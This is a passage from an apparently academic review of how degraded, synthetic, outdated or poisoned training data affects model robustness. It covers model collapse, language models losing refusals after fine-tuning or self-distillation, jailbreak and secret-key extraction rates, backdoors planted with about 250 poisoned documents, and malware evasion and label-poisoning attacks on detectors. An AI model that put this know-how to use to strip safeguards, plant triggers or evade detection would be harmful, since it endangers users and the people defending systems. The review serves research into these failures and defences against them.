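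To see whether the same happens in language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. For each later generation, they took the best model so far and fine-tuned it on text that the previous generation had produced. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 34 after training on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original data. It rose only slightly when they kept a random 10% of that data in each generation.

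The later models' output contained more text that was very likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Collapse can therefore add errors to the data as well as remove rare cases from it.

Replacing the old data is what makes the loss permanent. If each synthetic sample instead joins everything collected before, a rare kind in the original data can become scarcer but cannot vanish. Common kinds also stay closer to their true shares. When ten samples, one real and nine synthetic, replace each other in turn, their random errors add up, and the expected squared error in a kind's share is about ten times that of the real sample alone. When they accumulate, the newest sample is only a half of the data, then a third, then a quarter, so its error counts for less and less:

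$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{10^2} \approx 1.55$$

This total never exceeds 1.65, however many samples follow. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers that found that accumulation limits errors in this way, including *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024).

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the theory to many models that learn from one another. They prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, that errors stay under control if every model receives information from a reliable source, even if only through other models. Training on the web probably resembles accumulation more than replacement, since old pages mostly stay online as new ones appear. But researchers disagree about how safe it is to mix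 real and synthetic data, partly because they define collapse differently. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse.

Filtering can also help. Yi and colleagues trained a small generator on 500 real handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly. When an outside verifier discarded poor digits before each round, the generator improved until its digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Their theory predicts that such gains stall or reverse if the verifier is biased, because the generator gradually takes on the verifier's errors.

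### Whether losing rare cases makes a classifier easier to fool

Model collapse could plausibly make classifiers easier to fool with adversarial examples. Xiong and colleagues' review found that models are easier to fool where training examples are sparse and on classes with few examples. Collapse removes examples from those same parts of the data. A classifier trained on the output of a late generation of models would see few or no examples there, and an attacker could craft inputs that fall in those gaps.

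A classifier trained on degraded data may get rare inputs wrong even without an attack. This can lower the attack success rate, which counts only inputs the classifier gets right before the attack. Suppose a detector catches all of 100 malicious files, 90 of common kinds and 10 of rare kinds, and an attack gets 45 of the common files and 9 of the rare ones past it. The attack success rate is 54%. If training on collapsed data makes the detector miss all the rare files but handle the common ones as before, the attack succeeds on 45 of the 90 files the detector still catches, or 50%. The detector then appears slightly harder to fool, even though it now misses rare malware without any attack.

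Several results cast doubt on another assumption in the argument, that rare examples make a model robust. Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained networks tended not to learn rare examples, and Dong and colleagues' networks lost little robustness when trained without the images that adversarial training handled worst. For experiments with a million generated images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class. Those were probably the most typical images, and the resulting networks were still very robust. If robust networks make little use of unusual examples, losing those examples should reduce accuracy more than robustness.

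This evidence is inconclusive. The images Dong and colleagues discarded were hard to learn but not necessarily rare, and Wang and colleagues still trained on all the real images. Ordinary networks memorise rare examples, so collapse might affect them differently from adversarially trained ones. Wrong labels may also matter more than lost diversity. If a late-generation model produces a blur that could be a cat or a dog, and the blur is labelled "cat" in the training set, the classifier may memorise the mistake. The experiments with wrong labels give good reason to expect that this would increase adversarial risk.

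### Ten generations of a code model

Security researchers often train language models on other models' output. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. In ten of them (13.9%), researchers had trained a model on text generated by language models, and none of the ten discussed the risk of collapse. Excluding the 27 papers that involved no training, the share rises to 22%. These figures don't show how many of the models had deteriorated.

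Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned a small code-writing model on 50,000 samples of Python. They then trained nine more generations in the same way, each on code written by the previous one, and used the first model to measure the perplexity of every generation's code. Both the average and the spread increased, so the code became steadily harder for the first model to predict.

Evertz and colleagues warn that a model that deteriorates this way might write subtly flawed code or detect fewer vulnerabilities. Both would be ordinary errors rather than the result of an attack. The researchers measured the later models' perplexity, which does not show how easily an attacker could manipulate them, and did not test the models against attacks.

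The same paper measures attack success, but on other models. Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, then tried 1,000 times to extract it with 16 kinds of prompt. They compared models before and after quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. The attacks extracted the key from one version of CodeLlama in 18% of attempts at full precision and 70% when it was stored with only two bits per parameter. For one version of Llama 2, the same compression lowered the figure from 6% to 2%. These results are limited evidence about degraded training data, because compression damages a model directly, but they show that damage to a model can make it either easier or harder to attack.

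### The missing test across generations

There seems to be no published study of attacks on successive generations of models trained on each other's output. The closest is *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), in which an attacker influences which outputs enter the next round of training and so steers the generator away from what its users want. Adding real data in each round only partly prevented this. Because the attack poisons the training data, the study does not show whether model collapse makes models easier to fool with adversarial inputs.

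The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could train a generator on CIFAR-10, train a second on the first one's images, and continue for ten generations. In one branch, each generation's images would replace the previous data, and in another they would accumulate alongside the real images. At every generation, researchers would train a new classifier, keeping the architecture, number of images and training recipe the same. They would also train some classifiers adversarially, since robust networks may depend less on rare examples.

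All the classifiers would face the same real test images and the same attacks. The attacks on the ordinary networks would have to be weak, such as those within Singh and colleagues' limit of 1. The main measure would be the attack success rate on images that every generation classifies correctly before the attack. If that rate rose with each generation in the replacement branch, the TechRadar author would be right about collapsed data.

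Two further comparisons could reveal the cause of any increase in vulnerability. Relabelling the synthetic images by hand would remove the effect of wrong labels, and deleting rare images from the real training set would show the effect of lost diversity without any synthetic data. Yi and colleagues' 40 rounds of handwritten digits, with and without a filter, would be enough for a small first version of the experiment.

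## Studies of language models trained on poor or harmful text

When a language model is used as a classifier, an attacker can alter a text so that the model mislabels it, as in Howe and colleagues' tests with spam and film reviews. A chatbot can also fail by complying with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse, or by following an instruction hidden in a document it is reading (prompt injection). A model that gets worse in one of these respects may be no worse in the others, so each needs its own test.

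Models need to be tested on harmful requests both in plain words and as jailbreaks. A model that complies with a plain request hasn't been fooled, but has made an ordinary mistake, like a detector that misses an unaltered malware file. In a jailbreak, the counterpart of evasion, an attacker takes a request that the model would refuse and reworks it until the model complies. Results on the two tests can differ widely. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), four generations of Google's Gemma models gave harmful answers to between 4.6% and 11.3% of plain requests. After an automated search turned the requests into attacks, the range was 12.3% to 33.7%. The same generation did worst on both tests and the same one did best, so the two weaknesses are probably related, but the rate on one test can't be used as a substitute for the rate on the other.

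### Junk posts from social media

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four language models to predict the next token in Twitter/X posts, a method called continued pretraining. They defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. In the second, another language model classified posts as either high quality or junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 76% of the time.

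The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a small Qwen3. Each training set held about 1.2 million tokens. Junk made up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the set, and control posts made up the rest. After training on these sets, every model went through instruction tuning on 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset, which teaches a model to answer requests. The original models received the same tuning for comparison.

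These are the results for Llama 3 with the first definition of junk:

| Training posts | Science questions | Long-text tasks | Risk on AdvBench | Risk on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| 0% junk (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 68.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 70.6 |
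| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 70.8 |

Higher scores are better in the first two columns and worse in the last two. The risk scores are GPT-4o's ratings of how harmful each answer was, not the share of requests that the model answered. Science scores fell steadily as the share of junk grew, mostly because the model skipped some or all of its reasoning before answering. Risk on AdvBench jumped between 20% and 50% junk and then levelled off.

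Neither safety test used inputs adapted to the models. AdvBench is a list of plain harmful instructions, and the HH-RLHF items are people's earlier attempts to draw harmful answers from a chatbot, reused unchanged. Xing and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or hidden instructions. Their results show that the models became more likely to give harmful answers, but not that an attacker could more easily overcome the remaining refusals.

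Training sometimes weakened refusals even without junk. With the second definition, Llama 3's risk on AdvBench rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after training on high-quality posts alone, and to 84.4 after training on junk alone. With the first definition, the gap between junk and control was 20.8 points for Llama 3, 16.8 for the smallest Qwen model, 7.4 for Qwen3 and only 1.2 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

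Xing and colleagues also separately tested the two parts of their first definition, popularity and length, again with Llama 3. Training on popular posts of any length, rather than unpopular ones, lowered the score on science questions by 16.6 points and raised the risk score on AdvBench by 6.4. Training on short posts, whatever their popularity, lowered the science score by 10.0 points and raised the risk score by 28.6. Popular posts therefore did more damage to science performance but much less to safety, which is not what we would expect if worse performance made a model unsafe.

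The researchers then tried to repair the Llama 3 model trained on all-junk posts. They used up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, or up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text followed by instruction tuning. The best results were still well short of the original model:

| Test | Gap before repair | Gap after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long-text tasks | 22.9 | 9.0 |
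| Risk on AdvBench | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage persists. That may be true of reasoning, but the test was hardly a fair one for safety, because earlier work had shown that tuning on Alpaca itself weakens refusals. This tuning may also partly explain why the original Llama 3, which received it too, already scored 61.4 for risk.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

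In the earlier study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on ordinary datasets of instructions and answers. They gave the chatbots 330 plain harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The table shows the share that received the worst rating each time.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) |
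|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

People built these datasets to make models more useful, so the data was not degraded in any ordinary sense. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the rise in harmful responses. The model may lose what it learned in safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%. Training on ten openly harmful examples raised the same model's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

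Later researchers asked which harmless examples weaken safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study that attributed this effect mainly to lists, bullet points and mathematical formats. In *DataShield* (2026), researchers scored each example by how far it shifted the model's internal representations towards compliance. They could then identify which examples in harmless datasets weakened safety most and which posed little risk. A person reading the examples might well see no difference in quality. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that the surface meaning of fine-tuning data does not reveal how risky it is.

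Training meant to improve a model's reasoning can be especially damaging to its refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) compares models before and after training on reasoning problems in mathematics, science and code. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test. Afterward, they complied with between 60% and 95%. One of them was trained on only 1,000 examples. Training on junk posts, which made models worse at reasoning, also weakened refusals.

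Flawed training data can make a model behave badly even when no attacker has crafted an input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes research in which models fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved in unrelated conversations in up to 50% of cases, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

### Lost refusals and lost robustness

A rise in successful jailbreaks may only mean that a model has forgotten some of its safety training. Suppose a model complies with 5 of 100 harmful requests in plain form and with 24 when someone attacks it. The attack has overcome 19 of 95 refusals, or 20%. After fine-tuning, the model complies with 30 in plain form and 44 under attack. The total under attack has nearly doubled, but the attack has overcome 14 of 70 refusals, which is again 20%. The model refuses less often, but the refusals that remain are no easier to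 overcome. (As with the two malware detectors, a fair comparison would use only requests that the model refused in plain form both before and after fine-tuning.)

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on six datasets and ran three automated adversarial attacks on each version. The last column shows scores on a test of general knowledge.

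| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 68.0 |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | 67.9 |
| Engineering | 20.0% | 68.1 |
| Law | 21.7% | 68.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 68.0 |
| Harmful answers, first set | 42.5% | 67.1 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 61.7% | 66.5 |

Training on the harmful datasets made attacks succeed two to three times as often, although the models lost little knowledge. Pandey and colleagues also report increased vulnerability after training on the law and cybersecurity data, but those differences are too small to rely on. The success rates for the separate attacks are all consistent with a test of 80 requests. If the test was that size, the largest rise from any harmless dataset, five percentage points under one attack, amounts to four more requests on which the attack succeeded.

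Training on Alpaca did far less damage in Pandey and colleagues' experiments than in Qi and colleagues'. The two studies used different models and tests, and Pandey and colleagues stopped training early and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Qi and colleagues had found that gentler training settings generally preserved more of the safety training, so the training method may explain part of the difference.

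It is also unclear how much of the rise after training on harmful data was a loss of robustness. A model that has learned to give harmful answers will probably comply with many of the same requests when they are made without a jailbreak, and the average success rates include those cases. Pandey and colleagues separately compared direct requests with jailbreaks and concluded that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the particular attack, which would be consistent with a loss of refusals.

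A developer can restore some lost refusals by adding examples of refusals to the training data, as Qi and colleagues did, but a model whose refusals have become easier to overcome would more likely need training on the attacks.

Poor training text could make models less vulnerable to hidden instructions. Xing and colleagues found that their models followed instructions badly after continued pretraining and recovered only partly with instruction tuning. A model that often fails to follow its user's instructions may also miss those an attacker has planted in a document. This would need testing, since a model that follows the wrong instructions could just as well be easier to hijack.

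### Repeated training on a model's own output

In two studies from 2026, researchers repeatedly trained language models on their own output and measured how often they refused harmful requests. One of them, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, covers self-evolving models, which improve through repeated rounds of training on material they help to produce. These models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% at the end. Most of the drop came in the first 200 training steps, and the pattern was the same across three model families and two training methods.

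The drop was much larger in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher is given extra text, such as feedback, and the student is trained to make the same predictions without it. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The study used 20 harmful prompts, which the original models refused or answered safely, and a short, harmless remark as the extra text.

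In the most damaging version, compliance with a separate set of plain harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the stage of training at which the models scored highest on two tests of misbehaviour, so these figures describe the worst point. A remark telling the model not to help caused no such rise.

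The models did as well as before in mathematics and in following instructions, so this was not model collapse. In preliminary tests, training on a model's own output did not have this effect when the prompts were random harmless ones, but it did when the researchers specially selected harmless prompts. With the selected prompts, Qwen3's compliance reached 83%, but its average harmfulness on StrongREJECT was only 24 on a scale of 0 to 100, so many of its answers may have been of little use to a criminal. The repeated training did more damage to larger models, whereas in Howe and colleagues' experiments larger models were often harder to fool.

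These tests measure refusals, so they don't fill the gap in research on attacks across generations. A jailbreak test that filled it would have to count only requests that every generation refuses in plain form. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' final Qwen3 model complied with 97% of plain requests, so an attacker would have almost no refusals left to overcome.

### Planted triggers

An attacker who can add text to the training data may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a particular phrase (the trigger) appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added to the training text 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

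The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, and that this offsets the dilution. Someone who can plant a few hundred pages on the web therefore doesn't need to control any fixed share of it.

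Such a small amount of text hardly degrades the data as a whole, and the models behaved normally without the trigger. Souly and colleagues checked this most closely with two other backdoors, one that made a model switch from English to German and one, added during fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests. Both models nearly always behaved normally when the trigger was absent, even if the input contained a similar phrase. The attacker can control how these models respond to inputs containing the trigger, but the models showed no sign of being easier to fool with other inputs. In Sanyal and colleagues' theory, by contrast, each wrong label that a model memorises makes nearby inputs vulnerable to any attacker who can find the mistake.

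An ordinary safety test can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues planted one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model gave answers with the worst rating to 4.2% of plain harmful instructions but to 63.3% of those that included the trigger. A backdoor may not last, however. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that a commercial chatbot goes through before release.

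## Experiments with malware detectors trained on outdated or poisoned data

Malware detectors can be trained on outdated or poisoned data, which the earlier experiments covered only partly or not at all. Training data goes out of date even if every label is correct, because malware authors keep writing new programs. When developers collect new files to replace the old ones, attackers can poison the training data by supplying some of those files.

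### How training data goes out of date

Concept drift can be rapid in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used Windows malware from 2024. In most months, 27% to 50% of the families (groups of related programs) had not appeared the month before.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how drift affects Android malware detectors. They trained detectors of seven designs on half of their 2021 apps. On average, these detectors missed 35.6% of the malware in the other half, 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024.

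Researchers can accidentally hide this decline if they pool files from several years and set some aside at random for testing. The detector then trains on malware from the same period as the test files, which is never possible when a company deploys one. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues addressed this problem in *TESSERACT* (2019), and McFadden and colleagues follow their recommendations by training on older files, testing on newer ones, keeping malware to a realistic share of the test and tracking performance over time.

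The share of malware in the test files matters because it affects what fraction of alarms are false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless files. If half of the test files are malicious, 98% of its alarms are correct, but that falls to 83% if only a tenth are malicious, as in McFadden and colleagues' data.

Developers can counter drift by retraining, but someone has to label the new files first, which may take expert analysis or a long run in an isolated environment. Active learning reduces this work by selecting the files whose labels should help most. McFadden and colleagues added 400 newly labelled apps a month, less than a tenth of the monthly average in their dataset, and chose those the detector classified with the least confidence. Other systems choose the files that differ most from the training data.

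An outdated detector can miss both new malware that wasn't designed to evade it and known malware that was altered to evade it. The two overlap in practice because malware writers change their programs partly to escape detection, so evasion causes some of the drift in malware over time. Experiments can still separate the two by altering only malware that the detector catches in its original form.

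### Attack success as detectors age

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They tested seven detector designs, including linear models, decision trees and neural networks. They trained each design on three different lists of app features, used training data from both 2021 and 2022, and repeated everything ten times.

Their attack, also called REPLICANT, adds code from harmless apps to a malicious one without changing what the malware does. It learns which additions work by training on a substitute detector. In the black-box tests, the real target returned only a label of malicious or harmless for each app. The attack had 20 tries per app and succeeded on 78.8% of malware from the year after the target's training data, compared with 59.4% for adding code at random.

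The detectors' ordinary mistakes and the attacks' success both increased with the age of the training data:

| Malware tested | Missed without an attack | REPLICANT success | Random additions success |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training year | 35.6% | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 63.8% | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 86.6% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95.0% | 95.4% | 87.6% |

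The figures for missed malware are for detectors trained on 2021 data. The attack results are averages across detectors from both training years, except in the last row, which covers only the older detectors because only they could be tested on malware from three years after their training data. All the attacks used apps that all seven detector designs caught.

Attack success therefore rose even among malware that the detector caught before it was modified. Random additions also worked much better on newer malware, so the rise did not depend on a skilled attacker. An old detector may score new malware closer to harmless apps, even when it still catches the malware, so a smaller change is enough to evade detection.

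Overall, most of the missed malware still came from ordinary mistakes. If the rates in the table applied to all the malware a detector caught, then out of 1,000 malicious apps from the training year, it would miss 356 without an attack and another 451 under the REPLICANT attack. Out of 1,000 from three years later, it would miss 950 without an attack and only 48 more with one. The attack success rate rises from 70% to 95%, even though the attack removes far fewer detections.

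The table does not isolate the effect of old training data, because the malware being tested changes from row to row. Malware from 2024 might be easier to disguise than malware from 2021. A cleaner test would use the same 2023 malware to attack two detectors of the same design, one trained on 2021 data and the other on 2022 data, and would include only apps that both detectors catch. McFadden and colleagues trained suitable detectors, but they average the two training years in their results by age.

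*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) comes closer to comparing old and new training data on the same malware. It tests two public detectors for Windows files, both built from decision trees. EMBER was trained on a dataset released in 2018, and EMBER2024 on files collected in 2023 and 2024. On one set of 44,607 malicious files, EMBER caught 42.1% and EMBER2024 97.6%. Automated tools for disguising malware also had much less success against EMBER2024.

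This is consistent with outdated data making a detector easier to fool, but EMBER2024 also had more training files and a more detailed description of each one. Either difference could have made it harder to evade.

### Fresh data can undo adversarial training

McFadden and colleagues also updated detectors with newer data and measured how this affected attacks. They combined monthly active learning with 15 rounds of adversarial training, each against a newly trained attacker.

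The table shows averages over the test period from 2022 to 2024. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. In these tests, the white-box attacker had learned with direct access to a detector's confidence scores. Both attackers kept the methods they had learned during the training period.

| Treatment of the detector | F1 score | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
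|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning that includes altered apps | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating the adversarially trained detectors with newer data made them much more accurate but also easier to evade. The success rate of white-box attacks rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, even though the new apps were correctly labeled and better represented current software. The monthly updates contained only unaltered apps, which probably weakened what the detectors had learned about altered ones.

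In the last version, the researchers also ran a round of adversarial training on each month's new malware and added the altered apps to the update. This kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary active learning and nearly all the robustness of adversarial training. The loss of robustness came from leaving altered apps out of the updates, not from using newer data.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that adapting to drift and resisting attack are "largely orthogonal", so improving one does little for the other. The first two rows of the table support this: active learning nearly doubled the F1 score of ordinary detectors but lowered attack success only slightly. Even that small drop may have occurred because the attackers did not adapt to the detectors' monthly updates. An attacker who practised on the updated detector might do as well as before.

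For the same reason, the very low success rates in the last three rows may understate how often attacks can succeed. When McFadden and colleagues trained new white-box attackers against adversarially trained detectors, the average success rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker.

Adversarial training also goes out of date when attackers find new techniques. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against attacks that used only half of the available pieces of harmless code. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while attackers with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. When detectors had trained against the full collection, attackers with the full collection succeeded 9.9% of the time. Training on incomplete examples of attacks clearly made detectors easier to fool, even though their ordinary training data was no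 older than that of the other detectors.

### A detector built to adapt to drift

Li and colleagues studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to handle drift. It turns each program file into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. During training, it learns to give old and new files similar internal representations, so that what it learns from many labelled old files also applies to new ones. Each month, the researchers trained it on malware from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the current month, then tested it on malware from the next month.

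The experiments used two attacks. The first, PGD, had full access to the detector and could change every pixel of the image by at most 2 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered image may not correspond to any working program. The second, MalGuise, altered the program file itself while preserving what the program does. It had access to the detector's confidence score but not to its design or parameters.

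Li and colleagues calculated attack success only on malware that the undefended detector and all eight defended versions caught. Depending on the month and the alarm threshold, this left between 54 and 541 files. The table shows the results for PGD at its larger limit and for MalGuise:

| Adversarial training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
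| Against PGD, smaller limit | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Against PGD, larger limit | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Against MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Against MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

PGD defeated the undefended detector every time at either limit. Training against PGD at the smaller limit reduced the attack's success at that limit to 3.2%, but gave little protection when the attacker could make larger changes. Training against MalGuise reduced that attack's success from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss of accuracy, but gave no protection against PGD. Training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. The detector with 10.2% in the table appears slightly more robust than the undefended one, but both figures varied widely between months.

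How much the older files helped depended on the attack. When Li and colleagues trained the detector against small PGD changes to the new files alone, PGD attacks on new malware still succeeded 28.6% of the time. Adding attacked versions of the old files cut this to 3.2%. With MalGuise, adding attacked versions of the old files reduced attack success by only another two percentage points, and the detector then missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues think MalGuise's changes are too specific to each program for what the detector learns from old files to carry over.

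None of these comparisons isolates the effect of drift, because every version of AdvDA received the same monthly updates. Li and colleagues also ran MalGuise against MalConv, a detector without drift adaptation, and evaded it more than 90% of the time. But MalConv has a different design and reads raw bytes. They suspect that both AdvDA's image network and its way of matching old and new files weaken the effect of small local changes. To separate these two effects, they would have to attack the same image network trained without drift adaptation.

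### When altered malware gets the wrong label

New training files are useful only if their labels are good, and for malware the labels often come from other detectors. Researchers commonly submit a file to VirusTotal, a service that scans it with about 70 antivirus programs, and call it malicious if enough of them flag it. McFadden and colleagues normally required two programs to flag a file, but repeated their black-box tests on a dataset labeled with a threshold of four.

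The stricter rule made malware easier to detect. Detectors trained on 2021 data missed 46.9% of 2022 malware, down from 63.8%. But REPLICANT's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, so the more accurate detectors were easier to fool.

McFadden and colleagues suggest two reasons for the rise. More malware qualified for the attack tests because all the detectors caught it, and the attackers had better substitute detectors to practise on. The second reason cannot explain the whole rise, because random additions do not rely on a substitute and their success still increased from 59.4% to 81.8%. This is another case in which accuracy and robustness moved in opposite directions, but the stricter rule changed both the training and the test data, so the result does not show that better labels made the detectors fragile.

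In experiments on poisoned training data, Košťál and Jureček changed the labels more directly. They considered a scenario in which someone releases disguised malware and developers collect it for training. If the developers rely on another detector for labels, and the disguise fools that detector too, the malware enters the training set labeled "harmless".

The researchers used automated tools to make tens of thousands of disguised Windows malware files. They kept some for testing and added others to the training data of detectors built like EMBER. They tested nine levels of disguised files, from 0.1% to 20% of the training set. At each level, they varied the share of added files given the wrong label across 11 settings, from none to all. This produced 99 detectors for each of two malware collections, one sorted by family and the other by type.

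In the family collection, a detector trained without any disguised files missed 26.1% of the disguised test files. When disguised files, all mislabeled, made up 0.5% of the training set, the figure rose to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases (here on a scale of 0 to 1), so a developer who tested only unaltered files would not have noticed the difference, as with Tao and colleagues' poisoned images.

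By contrast, the detector generally became harder to evade when all the added files were correctly labelled as malicious, or when only a tenth were mislabelled. This was in effect adversarial training. Once a fifth of the added files were mislabelled, evasion rose above the original level at every amount of added data. The smallest amount was 0.1% of the training set, so only one training file in 5,000 had the wrong label.

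In the type collection, the detector let 72.9% of the disguised files through even without poisoning. It tolerated more labelling mistakes, and adding disguised files still helped when a fifth of them were mislabelled, but larger shares of wrong labels raised evasion there too. In both collections, similar files could harm or protect the detector, depending on how many were labelled correctly.

In Paleka and Sanyal's CIFAR-10 experiment, a much larger share of human labelling mistakes hardly changed a network's robustness. The results probably differ because Košťál and Jureček's wrong labels were all on disguised malware, the same kind of file they later used to attack the detector. Many of these files share traces of the tools that made them, so a detector can learn that those traces indicate a harmless file without having to memorise individual mistakes.

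The test files came from the same tools as the poisoned ones, so the experiment does not show whether the detectors became easier to evade by other methods. The researchers also did not tailor the test files to each new detector. Their tools had found a disguise that worked against the original EMBER for 98.4% of the malware it caught in the family collection. An attacker who can practise on a detector may therefore find it easy to evade even if it was trained on clean data. Poisoning allows ready-made files to succeed without that practice.

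The experiment may differ from real use in some ways. Košťál and Jureček simulated the other detector's mistakes by setting the share of wrong labels themselves, whereas a real detector would probably mislabel the most convincingly disguised malware. They did not check that every altered program still worked. They also could not train on older files and test on newer ones, because they had no reliable dates for the files. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the detectors' scores, but argue that comparisons between the detectors remain valid.

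### Attacks on drift detectors

A company can use a drift detector, a model separate from its malware classifier, to find files that differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual ones, and developers add them to the next training set. An attacker must then make a malicious file that fools the classifier without looking unusual enough for an analyst to inspect.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked both models together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They used a set of Windows files and a set of Android apps. In most tests, the analyst could inspect 500 files from one month, about 8% of that month's Windows files or 12% of its Android apps.

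They tested two drift detectors. CADE converts each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the average of each class in the training data. If this distance is d, and the median distance for training files in the class is m, its anomaly score is

$$\text{anomaly} = \frac{|d - m|}{b\,m}$$

where b is a constant. A file is unusual if it has a high score for both the malicious and the harmless class. Transcendent instead compares a file with the training examples on the same side of the line between the two classes. It combines how typical the file is of its predicted class with how untypical it is of the other.

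Larger changes generally made the attack more successful against the classifier alone. With Windows files, one version of the attack succeeded 77.7% of the time at the smallest limit on changes and 100% at the largest. But when CADE was also in place, increasing an already large change could reduce the attack's overall success. The classifier scored the malware as more likely to be harmless, but the file no longer resembled ordinary harmless files, so CADE flagged it for inspection.

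Large changes worked better against Transcendent when it used the same kind of internal representation as CADE. Transcendent measures distance from the line between the classes, so it can treat a file far on the harmless side as typical even if few real files are nearby. A drift detector can limit evasion, but its effectiveness depends on what it counts as unusual.

Yang and colleagues then poisoned the training data through the drift detector. Their simulated attacker added a pattern to harmless files, which kept their correct "harmless" label, and submitted them for collection. The attacker aimed to plant a backdoor that would make the classifier label malware with the same pattern as harmless.

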